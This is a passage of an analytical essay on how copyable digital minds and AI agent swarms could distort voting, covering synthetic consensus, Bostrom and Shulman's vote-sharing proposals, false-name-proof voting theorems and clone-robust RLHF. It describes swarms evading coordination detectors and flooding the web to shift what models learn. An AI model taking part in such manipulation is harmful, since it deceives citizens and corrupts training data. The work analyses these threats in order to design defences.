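*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* that Bostrom co-wrote, warns of a more deliberate use of many accounts. One operator could run a swarm of AI agents with thousands of distinct personalities that join online communities and adjust what they write to the response they get. Because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, a swarm could persuade them that an opinion had broad support when it came from a single source. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus".

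Much of this is a forecast. The UBC News article *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, published by one co-author's university, says full-scale swarms "remain theoretical". It documents AI-generated deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and fabricated news outlets that take part in debates on climate policy and foreign aid. It also cites laboratory studies in which language models changed people's deeply held beliefs. None of this evidence shows that a swarm has changed the result of an election.

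The best-measured earlier campaign was a large Twitter operation run by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute its limited reach to human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, all of which language models can improve on. This is plausible, but people may also be harder to persuade in everyday life than in a laboratory, and making messages easier to produce would not change that.

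A swarm might have an easier time influencing AI systems. Language models learn from text on the web, so later models could pick up an opinion that thousands of false accounts repeat. Such a model would in effect give an opinion more weight because more accounts repeated it, even though no one designed it to count votes. UBC News mentions monitoring groups' reports that pro-Kremlin networks are already flooding the web to influence models this way. Those reports concern the networks' intent and do not establish that any model has changed its answers.

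Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms watch constantly for suspicious coordination, test their detectors against simulated swarms before elections, and offer users tools that label suspect posts. They also want an international observatory to collect evidence of influence campaigns. Existing detectors look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. A swarm can evade these detectors by varying its style and timing, but a group of honest copies might not try to. Four Anas who wrote to the city about its building plan could easily use the same phrases and make the same points, and a detector might flag them as one person with three false accounts.

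### From false accounts to copied people

Kiribati is the only one of these cases with evidence that extra participants helped someone win a real contest. The other cases mostly show that manufactured participants can cost as little as 49 cents each, and that a system can attract them even when the reward is uncertain. In Newark and on Moltbook, owners could multiply their participants without making any false statement, because the rules allowed one owner to have many companies or many agents.

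The cases are much weaker evidence of how copies would behave. A shell company votes as its manager decides, and a false account has no opinion of its own, so neither can show whether a lineage would stay loyal to the copy that enlarged it. The remedies were also easier to justify than a limit on copies would be. Newark could propose to end company voting without taking a vote away from any resident, and deleting a fabricated comment does not silence anyone. The additional candidates in Kiribati were real people with interests of their own, but nobody had created them to win.

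## What do Bostrom and Shulman propose for voting by digital minds?

Denying votes to a machine that was itself a person would be harder to justify than denying them to Newark's companies. The law professor Ryan Calo described such a machine in 2015, in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. He borrows a scenario from another law professor, James Boyle, who imagined an AI announcing that it is self-aware, with nobody able to disprove it, and asked whether people could still shut it down. In Calo's version, the machine has also read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". It claims that right for itself, and copying is the only way it knows to reproduce. Its copies then want to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually to vote.

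Calo calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox". A machine with the right to copy itself and the right to vote could make as many voters as it liked, so he asks which right it should lose. The Boston Globe (2017) quoted him on an AI that makes ten million versions of itself every second. At that rate, it would outnumber living humans in less than fourteen minutes. In his 2018 speech *Keynote Address*, Calo also asks whether an AI would have to wait 35 years before it could run for president. He thought such machines were a long way off and used them to show how much of the law assumes human biology.

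The copies' first demand would matter even if they never voted. The United States gives each state seats in the House of Representatives based on its total population, including children and other residents who can't vote. If copies counted as residents, a state with many of them would gain seats, and its human voters would choose the additional representatives.

Calo's question has more than two answers, because the machine's claims to copy itself and to have every copy vote conflict only if all votes must have equal weight. A society that gave up equally weighted votes could grant both claims. Shulman and Bostrom, who cite Calo's article, suggest something close to this.

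### How a majority could take control of property

Shulman and Bostrom wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Oxford University Press published it in 2021 in the collection *Rethinking Moral Status*. They start from the rapid copying described earlier and assume that digital minds could matter morally at least as much as humans do.

Many people already accept that the state should not discriminate when it hands out money, that citizens should have equal political rights, and that people should be free to reproduce. Together, these principles would give control of transfer payments and property to minds that can multiply at will.

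A strict utilitarian would go further and argue directly that, if digital minds gain more well-being from each unit of resources, humans should give them everything they have, even if humans die out as a result. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many ethical theories reject this, and some forbid taking one person's possessions to benefit another. But such a rule gives owners little protection if the majority can rewrite property law. A human who had lost her job to cheaper digital workers could live on her savings only as long as the majority let her keep them.

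Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible bargain in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They suggest that a digital economy could be so rich that humans would find this at least 90% as good as having everything. Both sides have reason to agree to it in advance, but once humans are a small minority, the digital minds can vote to take back the 0.01%.

David Mathers questions parts of this argument in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that gets well-being from resources with superhuman efficiency, and they list rapid reproduction as the first way to become one. Mathers objects that being numerous doesn't make anyone efficient, though he allows that they may just have put the passage in the wrong section. His objection doesn't affect the argument about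 voting, since a majority needs only numbers. But an AI that spent a fixed budget wherever it produced the most well-being would favour Ana's lineage for its size only if dividing the money among several Anas produced more total well-being than giving it all to one.

Mathers also denies that fairness requires an equal basic income. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people object, because disabled people need more. Humans could claim a larger stipend than uploads on the same grounds. This would help only until the number of uploads outgrew the budget. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 to spend and pays 100 humans 5,000 each and uploads 50 each. It can afford 10,000 uploads, and any further copy would mean cutting someone's stipend. The argument also doesn't apply to voting, because nobody needs extra votes to survive.

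He also questions whether digital minds will be cheaper to support than humans, since Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that they will. If running an upload cost more than a human worker's wage, employers would have little reason to copy one, and the digital majority might never appear.

### The test by human analogy

Shulman and Bostrom judge whether a protection for humans would be fair by asking whether we could accept the same measure if humans had the abilities of digital minds. The test rests on two principles, that a mind's moral status does not depend on what it is made of and that it does not depend on how the mind came to exist. Mathers observes that the first principle would not help Ana if only biological brains could be conscious, because it covers only minds that have the same experiences. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious.

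Shulman and Bostrom first imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. At one every five minutes, one parent would have more than 100,000 babies a year. If even a few people did this without the means to support their children, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would limit how fast people could reproduce. Parents might have to post a bond that covered their children's needs, or the state might issue permits under a quota.

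They then imagine that people could make exact duplicates of themselves. They expect constitutional changes to keep elections from going to whoever can afford the most duplicates. In the one example they give, the creator has to share her voting power with her copies. If Ana has one vote and makes three copies, the four of them share one vote. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if such measures would be acceptable for humans with these abilities, they may be acceptable for digital minds too.

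A bond would slow the race between lineages to make copies, but not end it. Suppose Ana must deposit 10,000 per copy for a year, and the money could otherwise have earned 5%. The bond adds 500 to the cost of each copy. In the earlier example with ten lineages, each would run 150 copies instead of 900, but together they would still spend 90% of what the influence was worth. A quota limits the number of copies directly, provided the state gives the permits to lineages. If every copy received a permit each year, the population could double annually, and if lineages could sell their permits, a rich one could legally buy enough to gain a majority. Vote sharing removes the incentive to make copies for influence, because extra copies add nothing to the lineage's total vote.

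Babies from the reactor would need care at once but could not vote for many years, so the reactor is a reason to limit reproduction to protect the budget. Only the duplicates threaten the next election, and for that case Shulman and Bostrom give the example of changing how votes count while leaving people free to make duplicates.

The test also assumes that if societies would probably do something, it is permissible for them to do it. But societies have restricted reproduction in ways that most people now condemn. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the case that Calo's machine has read, the Supreme Court struck down a state law for sterilising repeat offenders. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar concern about special privileges for humans, asking whether these would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

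The analogy is less convincing about who makes the rule. In the imagined case, humans in general can duplicate themselves, so voters who restrict duplication also restrict themselves, whereas real humans cannot copy themselves and would give up nothing by restricting digital minds. A stricter test would give the ability to only some humans and ask what those people could reasonably accept. They might accept vote sharing, since each of them would start with the same influence as a neighbour and could keep it by making no duplicates. They would have more reason to resist a ban on duplication, which would take something valuable from them and nothing from their neighbours.

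### Limit the copies or change the votes

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. In *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, Mathers mentions another possibility: leaving democracy unchanged and letting humans become a tiny electoral minority.

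Bostrom and Shulman's propositions are a long list of short claims, which they put forward "very tentatively". They think it is too early to call for government regulation. The 2023 version lists the work as forthcoming in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art* in 2025.

Minds can reliably support a cause without being copies of a voter or of each other. A company could train a million different minds to hold the same firm opinion about taxes. Vote sharing would not handle this case well, because a company usually has no vote to share. The minds would either get no votes or need them from somewhere else.

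Bostrom and Shulman also give two reasons for regulating reproduction, based on problems that no change to voting would solve. They argue that a society could not sustain a universal basic income if copying were unlimited, and that firms and states may create minds without a parent's concern for how those minds will live. A society that accepted these arguments would regulate reproduction anyway, and would only have to decide whether it also needed a new voting rule.

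A ban on mass replication probably wouldn't solve the problem, because some people would break the law. If Ana illegally made her nine extra copies the night before a vote, she would still win it, and a fine the following week would not reverse the result. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might give copies made through illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds created in other ways. This would make the crime less attractive and reduce the damage when it happens anyway. If the nine copies had no votes, making them would not help Ana win, though the rule would penalise copies who broke no law themselves.

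Cancelling the votes could also work where ordinary punishment does not, because the self-sacrificing members of a superorganism may not care what happens to them individually. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the goals of such a group or the people who created it. If the group's goal was to win the vote, cancelling its extra votes would defeat that goal.

### What each approach needs to work

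Enforcing a limit on copying requires knowing which minds are running. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They argue this mainly for reasons other than elections, such as the risk that an owner could secretly imprison, mistreat or copy a mind that had no way to call for help. To address this, they propose something like the services that protect children from abuse. They are also concerned about dangerous AIs and about software piracy, which could amount to kidnapping if the software is a person.

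Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to inspect private machines without exposing everything on them. A digital mind would have full access to the computer, report whether it had found criminal activity, then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that owners could check how it worked. In Ana's case, it might report only that her computer held four copies when her permit covered two. They acknowledge that wider use of encryption could make some things easier to hide. Everyone would also need proof that the inspector was running the published code.

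If a city inspected a million computers at once, it might need a million copies of the inspector. These copies could be the largest lineage in the city and so create another counting problem. Denying them votes would already be a change to the city's voting rules.

A voting rule needs less surveillance than a limit on copying. A hidden copy has no vote, so officials need to examine only the minds that register. They can demand evidence of where each one came from, although a copy with altered memories might appear unrelated to the original. The rule would also apply to copies that a lineage made abroad to evade a national limit, since they would still have to register before they could vote. Bostrom and Shulman note that an organisation of loyal minds could spread across several countries and survive the actions of any single state.

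The protection is limited to voting. Copies who share a single vote can still earn money, fund campaigns and fill public debate with their opinions. If the city's AI accepts comments on the building plan from anyone, officials have no register on which to reduce the copies' weight. The rule also wouldn't affect an AI that adds up welfare. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. If they are right, such an AI must give ten identical Anas ten times the weight of one, whatever voting rights they have.

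### Who bears the cost

A limit on copying affects everyone who wants to make copies, including people with no interest in politics. Ana could no longer run 2,000 copies of herself as accountants during tax season. Bostrom and Shulman write that freedom of reproduction needs "adaptation" for AIs with superhuman reproductive capabilities, and they compare this with campaign finance laws that restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. The comparison fits vote sharing better than it fits a limit on copying, because campaign finance laws let a billionaire keep her fortune and only restrict how she uses it in politics. Vote sharing similarly lets Ana make her 2,000 accountants but gives them no additional votes.

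Vote sharing instead burdens the copies and the mind who made them. If four Anas divide their vote equally, each has a quarter of the say she remembers having. Ana can decide whether the copies are worth that loss, unless someone else copies her without permission. Suppose a political opponent steals her file and runs 99 copies. If all copies of Ana must draw on Ana's vote, her share falls to 1%. If whoever creates a copy must share, the thief's share falls instead. Shulman and Bostrom's example doesn't settle which rule should apply, because the creator and the original are the same person in it.

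### Minds made to agree

Shulman and Bostrom also consider protecting humans by influencing what the majority wants. Society could create a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to uphold human rights and who would design later generations to want the same. This relies on the ability to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, which the *Propositions* treat as a threat to democracy. The cause may be good, but a government that created a billion friendly voters would be hard to distinguish from a lineage that had packed the electorate.

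Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design minds in this way. Parents teach their children values, but many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to instill particular opinions. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that case and designing digital minds. A programmer may have no natural default to leave in place, and so must choose some set of preferences. An engineered desire might also conflict with a child's deeper inclinations, whereas a digital mind could be more unified. Both points concern whether the design harms the new minds, and neither shows that their votes would be independent evidence of support for the arrangement. Bostrom and Shulman later warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it.

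*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the propositions as too anthropomorphic. The critic thinks that talk of adapting rights understates the change, because an AI's makers choose what it will want and therefore what it will consent to. The critic imagines a Senate campaign that trains AIs to argue with voters online. The candidate loses, but the AIs go on posting. Silencing them might harm them more than silencing a human would harm the human, since they were trained to do this. But the critic denies that the dilemma should be treated as a question of free speech, because the AIs are still doing the work that the campaign made them want to do.

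The same could be true of minds made to vote. A mind whose only wish was to vote for lower taxes might suffer badly if a new law removed its vote, and this is easiest to prevent before anyone creates the mind. That is a reason to regulate the creation of such minds rather than change their voting rights, at least when companies design them from scratch. The reason applies less to Ana, whose wishes come from a human life and whose copies would want to vote for the same reasons as anyone else.

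One of the two authors said in a comment under the essay that the list was what remained of an abandoned book project. He guessed that reasoning by analogy works poorly in this area, but thought that reasoning from first principles might be at least as error-prone, and hoped that using both would be safer. This defends the human analogy only modestly, so the analogy needs support from other arguments.

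The essay also raises the question of whether very powerful minds would respect human rules. Its author suspects that people cooperate partly because they evolved among rough equals, and points to how humans treat weaker animals. Bostrom and Shulman's nearest answer is the "treaty bot", an AI that permanently enforces a treaty, constitution or law. People could make exact copies of a mind committed to minority rights, so that every enforcer shares that commitment. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that a tyrant could use the same method.

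Two parties who distrust each other might build a treaty bot together, but this fails if one hides a flaw that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less skilled party could build the bot and the more skilled one could inspect it, if the less skilled party can build one that is good enough. Humans facing a far more capable digital majority might be unable to do either, so they would have a better chance of securing a voting rule before that majority exists.

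## Can a voting rule be made immune to copying?

Making Ana and her copies share one vote works only if officials can tell which voters are copies. They would not need to know this if the voting rule were false-name-proof, meaning that nobody gains by taking part under more than one identity. Such rules exist, but in those that treat every option equally, the number of people who want each option has almost no effect on the result.

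### False names in auctions

The idea comes from research on internet auctions, where one bidder can easily open several accounts. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies auctions in which people can bid on combinations of goods. One example has two goods, which could be neighbouring plots of land. One bidder would pay 7 for either plot and 14 for both. A rival would pay 12 for both plots but nothing for only one.

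The auction uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard method in which the goods go to whoever values them most and each winner pays the amount that the other bidders lose because she took part. Under one name, the first bidder wins both plots and pays 12, which is what the rival would have gained without her. If she instead uses two names, each bidding 7 for one plot, each name pays only 5. Without the first name, the rival would win and gain 12, but when it takes part the second name gains 7 instead, so the first name has cost the others 5. The second name pays 5 for the same reason, so her total payment falls from 12 to 10.

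That bidder would have won anyway, but extra names can also change the winner. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which Bob would pay up to $100 for a pair of items and Alice would pay up to $80. Alice bids $80 for each item under separate names, wins both and pays $20 for each.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can be false-name-proof and also always give the goods to the people who value them most. A seller who gives up the second aim can sell everything as one lot to the highest bidder at the second-highest price, so that splitting a bid achieves nothing. But if two people would each pay 7 for one plot, and a third would pay 12 for both, the third person gets land that was worth a total of 14 to the other two.

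### Conitzer's theorem

Voters usually pay nothing, so a voting rule cannot discourage extra identities by charging for them. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007; final version 2008) worked out which rules remove the incentive to add identities without a charge. Each voter ranks the options, and the rule may use chance to pick a winner. Conitzer calls a rule anonymity-proof if no voter ever benefits from staying away or from casting additional votes, even votes that differ from her first. He also requires the rule to be neutral, meaning that it treats all the options alike.

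The theorem states that the neutral, anonymity-proof rules are exactly those that work as follows:

- With some fixed probability p, the rule picks one of the options uniformly at random.
- Otherwise, it draws two options uniformly at random. If at least one person votes and every voter prefers the same option of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

Any p from 0 to 1 gives such a rule, and p = 0 makes the most use of the votes. With only two options, the rule with p = 0 is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise toss a coin.

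Suppose the assistant uses this rule to decide whether to sell the house, and one Ana wants to sell. If all the other voters agree with her, her single vote is enough. If they are divided, a coin toss decides the outcome however she votes. If they all want to keep the house, her vote forces a coin toss, and a thousand more votes from new copies would not improve her chances. The drawback is that the rule also requires a coin toss when 999 voters want one outcome and only 1 wants the other.

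Copying could even hurt her. If everyone supports the sale and one new copy turns against it, the chance that the sale is approved falls from 100% to 50%.

Conditions from Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, show why the two-option rule has to be so unresponsive. Let P(a, b) be the chance that option A wins when a people vote for it and b vote against. Another vote for A cannot lower P, because nobody may benefit from staying away, and a second or later vote for A cannot raise P, because nobody may benefit from voting twice. Once A has one vote, further votes for A therefore leave P unchanged, and the same is true of votes for B. So P(999, 1) must equal P(1, 1), which neutrality fixes at one half. Only a unanimous vote can have a different result, and if that vote is for A, A's chance of winning is 1 − p/2.

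The problem gets worse with more options. Suppose the city uses the rule with p = 0 to choose among five building plans, and all 1,000 residents like plan A best. The rule draws a pair that includes A only 40% of the time, so the plan everyone likes best usually loses. With three plans, A would win two times out of three, but if 999 residents rank the plans A, B, C and one ranks them C, B, A, every pair is in dispute and each plan has a one-in-three chance.

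### Rules that favour one option

Conitzer's condition rules out gains from any additional votes, but exact copies might all vote the same way. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) therefore test a weaker condition, that a voter gains nothing from exact duplicates of her own ballot. They consider rules that don't use chance and voters who are never indifferent between two options.

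Even this condition makes the number of identical ballots irrelevant. A voter must not gain when someone adds a duplicate of her ballot, and whoever casts the duplicate has the same preferences and must not gain by staying away. For both of them, the result with the duplicate is therefore neither better nor worse than the result without it. Since these voters are never indifferent between two results, the result must be the same, so nine hundred identical ballots have the same effect as one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that no such rule can be neutral. If one voter wants A and another wants B, a rule that doesn't use chance can only pick a winner by favouring one of the options or one of the voters.

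A rule that favours one option is sometimes acceptable. For example, Ana's assistant could be allowed to sell the house only if every copy agreed. A copy who wanted to sell would gain nothing by making more copies, and one who wanted to keep the house could already veto the sale. This rule is reasonable for a few people who own something together, but in a city of 8,000 it would let any one resident block every change.

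Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a similar rule, from earlier work by Fioravanti and Massó, for choosing several things at once. To pass, each item needs support from either at least one voter or all of them. The rule depends on voters judging each item separately. For example, a voter must think that adding a library improves a list of projects if and only if they would want the library by itself. This condition fails for someone who would welcome either of two car parks but not both.

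If voters can have any preferences over lists, no rule can meet all five of these conditions: voters never gain by duplicating their ballots, they never gain by staying away, any list can win, the rule treats all items alike, and it uses only each voter's favourite list. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that allowing even one preference of the car-park kind is enough to make this impossible.

### When extra identities cost money

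Conitzer's theorem assumes that additional votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer instead give each voter one free vote and make every further vote cost something. Suppose winning is worth v to her and an extra vote costs c. She has no reason to buy the vote if it raises her chance of winning by c/v or less. The rule that follows the majority most closely within this limit still obeys a unanimous vote. When both sides have votes and A is ahead by d, A wins with probability

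min(1, 1/2 + d × c/v).

If v is 100 and c is 1, each vote of A's lead adds one percentage point to its chance of winning, and a lead of 50 makes A certain to win. If c is 0.001, A needs a lead of 50,000. In general, the lead needed for certainty is half the number of votes that someone could buy for the value of winning.

| Cost of an extra vote (v = 100) | Lead needed for certainty | Voters needed if 51% support one side |
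|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 25,000 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 2,500,000 |

Wagman and Conitzer prove that if each voter's preference is an independent random draw, the chance that the majority gets its way approaches 1 as the electorate grows, which is far better than a coin toss. The lead that guarantees the majority a win stays the same, but the typical lead gets larger, so chance decides fewer results.

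But the electorate may have to be enormous when votes are cheap and voters are evenly divided. If c is 1, an evenly divided electorate of 10,000 would produce a lead below 50 about 38% of the time. If c is 0.001, even eight billion evenly divided voters would produce a lead below 50,000 about 42% of the time.

At prices from the earlier examples, the rule would require large leads. If influence is worth 1,000,000 and a copy costs 100, a side needs a lead of 5,000 votes to be certain of winning. The closest question in Newark's referendum passed by 769 votes, which would have given the winning side only a 58% chance under this rule. The broadband industry's campaign paid $4.2 million for its 8.5 million fake comments. If success was worth at least that much, a side in a vote with the same price per copy would need a lead of at least 4.25 million to be certain of winning, which is more than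 the total number of genuine comments.

Wagman and Conitzer point out that voters can face different costs, as long as nobody pays less than c. Designers therefore have to base the rule on the lowest cost any voter faces. If one lineage can run a copy for 25 while everyone else pays 100, the lead needed in the earlier example rises from 5,000 to 20,000 for everyone. If copies earn enough to cover their hardware, c is zero and the best rule is again to toss a coin unless everyone agrees.

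The city could try to restore the defence by charging a fee to vote. Officials who can't recognise copies would have to charge everyone, even for a first vote. Wagman and Conitzer note that once the first vote costs something, no rule can ensure that everybody has a reason to take part. Someone who cares only mildly about the result would stay at home, and a fee high enough to deter a rich lineage would exclude many poor residents.

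### When copies share the bill

The rule also assumes that each voter pays for her own extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer give an example in which winning is worth 1, an extra vote costs 0.15, and there is a tie with two people on each side. A person who buys an extra vote alone pays 0.15 for an improvement worth 0.15. If both people on her side buy one, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for an improvement worth 0.3.

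Preventing this requires a stricter limit, because an extra vote benefits every supporter while the group can split the cost. When k people already support A, the next vote for A may raise A's chance of winning by at most c/k, taking v as 1. Wagman and Conitzer find the rule that follows the majority most closely within this limit. With c at 0.15, five votes for A against one give A an 81% chance of winning, whereas the rule for separate voters would make A certain to win.

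A larger electorate no longer solves the problem. The limit on each vote's effect shrinks as the number of supporters grows, so a two-to-one majority gets about the same advantage in a city as in a country. In a very large electorate where neither side has more than two-thirds of the voters, the majority's choice loses at least 40% of the time if c is 0.1, and at least 49% of the time if c is 0.01.

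Human voters might find it hard to organise such a group and make everyone pay. It would be much easier for a lineage with a joint account, and the loyal superorganisms that Shulman describes would hardly need an agreement. Designers who expected such lineages would have to use the stricter rule, which is close to a coin toss when copies are cheap.

An election organiser could also tolerate some extra identities and estimate how much damage they do. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* models each voter as independently drawing a random number of identities. The organiser can influence those numbers with puzzles that are hard for computer programs, and wants a statistical test of whether the right side won.

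Suppose 550 people support a plan and 450 oppose it, and each has two identities on average, with a standard deviation of one. The supporters should lead by about 200, give or take 32, so the organiser could trust the result. But if one opponent had 2,000 copies, the plan would lose. Comparing the lead with the variation expected by chance is useful against many small cheats, but much less so against a single large lineage whose size isn't random.

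### Discounting voters who resemble each other

A rule can follow the majority more closely if it takes account of who the voters are. One suggestion for uploads is to give less weight to a mind that resembles the other voters' minds. The weight might depend on how much extra information is needed to describe that mind, given descriptions of everyone else. Once Ana had been counted, a thousand exact copies of her would add almost no weight. This would also weaken the incentive to strip copies down, because a simple mind takes little information to describe and so would get little weight.

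*⿻ Voting*, a chapter of *Plurality*, a book on collaborative technology and democracy, starts from the fact that independent votes tend to cancel out. If 10,000 people each vote by tossing a coin, one side typically wins by around 100 votes. One person who controls 10,000 votes always moves the result by 10,000. The statistician Lionel Penrose concluded that a bloc's voting weight should grow only with the square root of its size, so a group of 100 copies would have a weight of 10.

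The square-root rule is open to a Sybil attack. A lineage of 100 copies has a weight of 10, but if it can register as two unrelated lineages of 50, their combined weight is about 14, and if it can register as 100 unrelated voters, their combined weight is 100. *Plurality* notes that the rule is ideal only when each bloc is perfectly united and completely independent of the others.

The chapter therefore suggests a partial "correlation discount" that would depend on how closely voters are connected. It cites *Decentralized Society*, a 2022 paper by Glen Weyl, Puja Ohlhaver and Vitalik Buterin, in support. The system might also look for a few underlying factors that explain how people vote and treat those factors as the real voters.

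Plurality does not specify a formula, but a simple one shows how a discount could work. Give voter i the weight

wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₙ),

where sᵢⱼ measures how similar voters i and j are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for exact copies. Everyone has a similarity of 1 to herself, so a voter who resembles nobody else has a full vote and four exact copies have a quarter each. If n voters all resemble each other to the same degree s and resemble nobody else, their total weight is

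n/(1 + (n − 1)s).

Statisticians use the same expression to work out how many independent opinions a group of correlated opinions is worth.

| Voters in the group | Total weight if s = 0.9 | Total weight if s = 0.5 | Total weight if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.60 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.98 | 9.17 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 9.99 |

Suppose four Anas with a similarity of 0.9 support the city's building plan, and three unrelated residents oppose it. If every vote counts equally, the Anas win four to three. With the discount, they lose 1.08 to 3, and even 10,000 Anas would lose against the same three residents.

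### Copies that look different and people who agree

A lineage can defeat the discount by making its copies look less alike. Ana could give each copy a different favourite colour, taste in music and set of memories without changing their opinion of the building plan. If this reduced their measured similarity from 0.9 to 0.1, the weight of 100 copies would rise from 1.11 to 9.17. A measure based on information would be especially easy to manipulate, since random memories take little effort to produce but a lot of information to describe.

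The system could respond by comparing only how people vote, which is a more relevant measure. A lineage that cared only about taxes could then make its copies look independent by having them vote at random on every other question. It would lose some influence over those questions, but it doesn't care about them. The discount would work better against a lineage with opinions about everything, because its copies would have to vote against their own views to look independent.

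Comparing votes also penalises people who agree without having copied anyone. Suppose 1,000 people live next to a proposed waste incinerator and all object to the smoke. If their similarity is only 0.05, the formula gives them a combined weight of about 20, even though each of them would breathe the smoke and they may have nothing in common except where they live.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on what the vote is for. If the city wants to know whether the incinerator is safe and all 1,000 residents read the same leaflet, their agreement is not much better evidence than the leaflet, so a discount is reasonable. But if the vote is meant to protect people's interests, 1,000 people who face the same harm have 1,000 interests at stake, and a discount ignores most of them.

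Plurality defends discounting groups that already have close ties. Ordinary majority voting can let the same group win every time. If established allies have less combined weight, politicians have a reason to build coalitions across existing divisions. The formula also appeals to minorities because it can give them almost as much weight as a much larger group. In a city with a majority of 900 and a minority of 100, each with an internal similarity of 0.5, the weights are 2.00 and 1.98.

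This may be welcome to a minority that always loses, but it gives the other 800 people almost no say. Its only justification to the incinerator's neighbours is that their loss serves a wider purpose. A better reply would be to discount only the part of people's agreement that comes from copying or coordination. That would require knowing why people agree, and *Plurality* acknowledges that taking social connections into account depends on identity systems that can record them.

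A similarity discount can also create a new reason to copy. If a rival makes 99 minds that closely resemble Ana but disagree with her about the building plan, the formula gives each of the 100 similar minds about a hundredth of a vote. Ana loses almost all her influence to the rival's 99 minds. This resembles the theft of Ana's file, except that the rival needs only a good imitation of her. A rule that uses this discount is therefore not false-name-proof, even though it stops Ana from gaining by making exact copies of herself.

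### Duplicates in the data that train AI systems

Training an AI on human preferences raises a related problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. An algorithm uses these choices to give every possible answer a score, and developers train the AI to produce answers that score well. The annotators are like voters, and the answers are like the options they vote on.

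In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study the effect of duplicated options, meaning several nearly identical answers in the data. Duplicates can arise without any attempt to cheat, because language models write many of the answers and often produce similar ones. Someone could also add them deliberately.

The standard algorithm ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates against all the other answers, much like the Borda count. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60%, and B's is 57.5%. If someone adds a second C with a few words changed, A's average is still 60%, but B's rises to 63.3% because it now has two weak opponents instead of one. B moves ahead of A, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

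Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard algorithm is vulnerable to near-duplicates of this kind. They propose giving an answer less weight the more it resembles other answers. If the two Cs in the example each count for half, B's average returns to 57.5% and A leads again. They also prove that, under their method, adding a near-duplicate cannot change the scores significantly. The proof assumes that each annotator values similar answers similarly, so it depends on a measure of distance between answers that reflects which differences matter. Replacing an adjective with a synonym should hardly change an answer's value, but adding the word "not" could reverse it.

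They also tested the method on language models' answers to a single prompt, with language models acting as the annotators. Adding duplicates changed the standard algorithm's scores much more than the new method's. One prompt is a narrow test, and AI annotators may disagree with each other less than people do.

The copied AI models in the leaderboard studies by Hays and colleagues and by Fleisig and colleagues were also duplicated options. The vote-rigging studies by Huang and colleagues and by Min and colleagues concerned extra votes, which discounting similar options would not stop.

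The same is true in RLHF. Suppose 600 annotators compare answers A and B, and 360 of them prefer A. If 400 copies of Ana join them and all prefer B, support for A falls from 60% to 36%. The new method would not change this result, because there are still only two answers and they are not alike. To correct it, the algorithm would have to give less weight to similar annotators, which would also reduce the weight of separate people who simply agree.

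Duplicated options are easier to handle than duplicated annotators because an answer has no interests of its own. If the algorithm wrongly treats two answers as duplicates, it may learn less about what people prefer, but every annotator's choices still count. When it mistakes two annotators for copies, at least one of them loses some influence.

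## Can proof of personhood stop one person from counting many times?

If every voter could prove that she was a distinct person, officials would not need a similarity discount, which can mistake people who agree with each other for copies. Proof-of-personhood schemes certify that an account belongs to one unique human, ideally without revealing which one.

A proof-of-personhood scheme has to establish that the account holder is human, since otherwise anyone could enrol a program, and that she hasn't already enrolled under another name. She must also still control the account when it is used to vote. An issuer can check the first two conditions once, when she enrols, but she might sell the account the next day.

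It is hard to check that each person enrols only once while protecting their privacy. An issuer that only needs to know whether Ana is human can test her and delete the results. To check whether she has enrolled before, it has to compare her with everyone already enrolled, so it must keep some data that lets it recognise them. The main exception is a test that everyone takes at the same time, because nobody can be in two places at once.

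### How to catch a second enrolment

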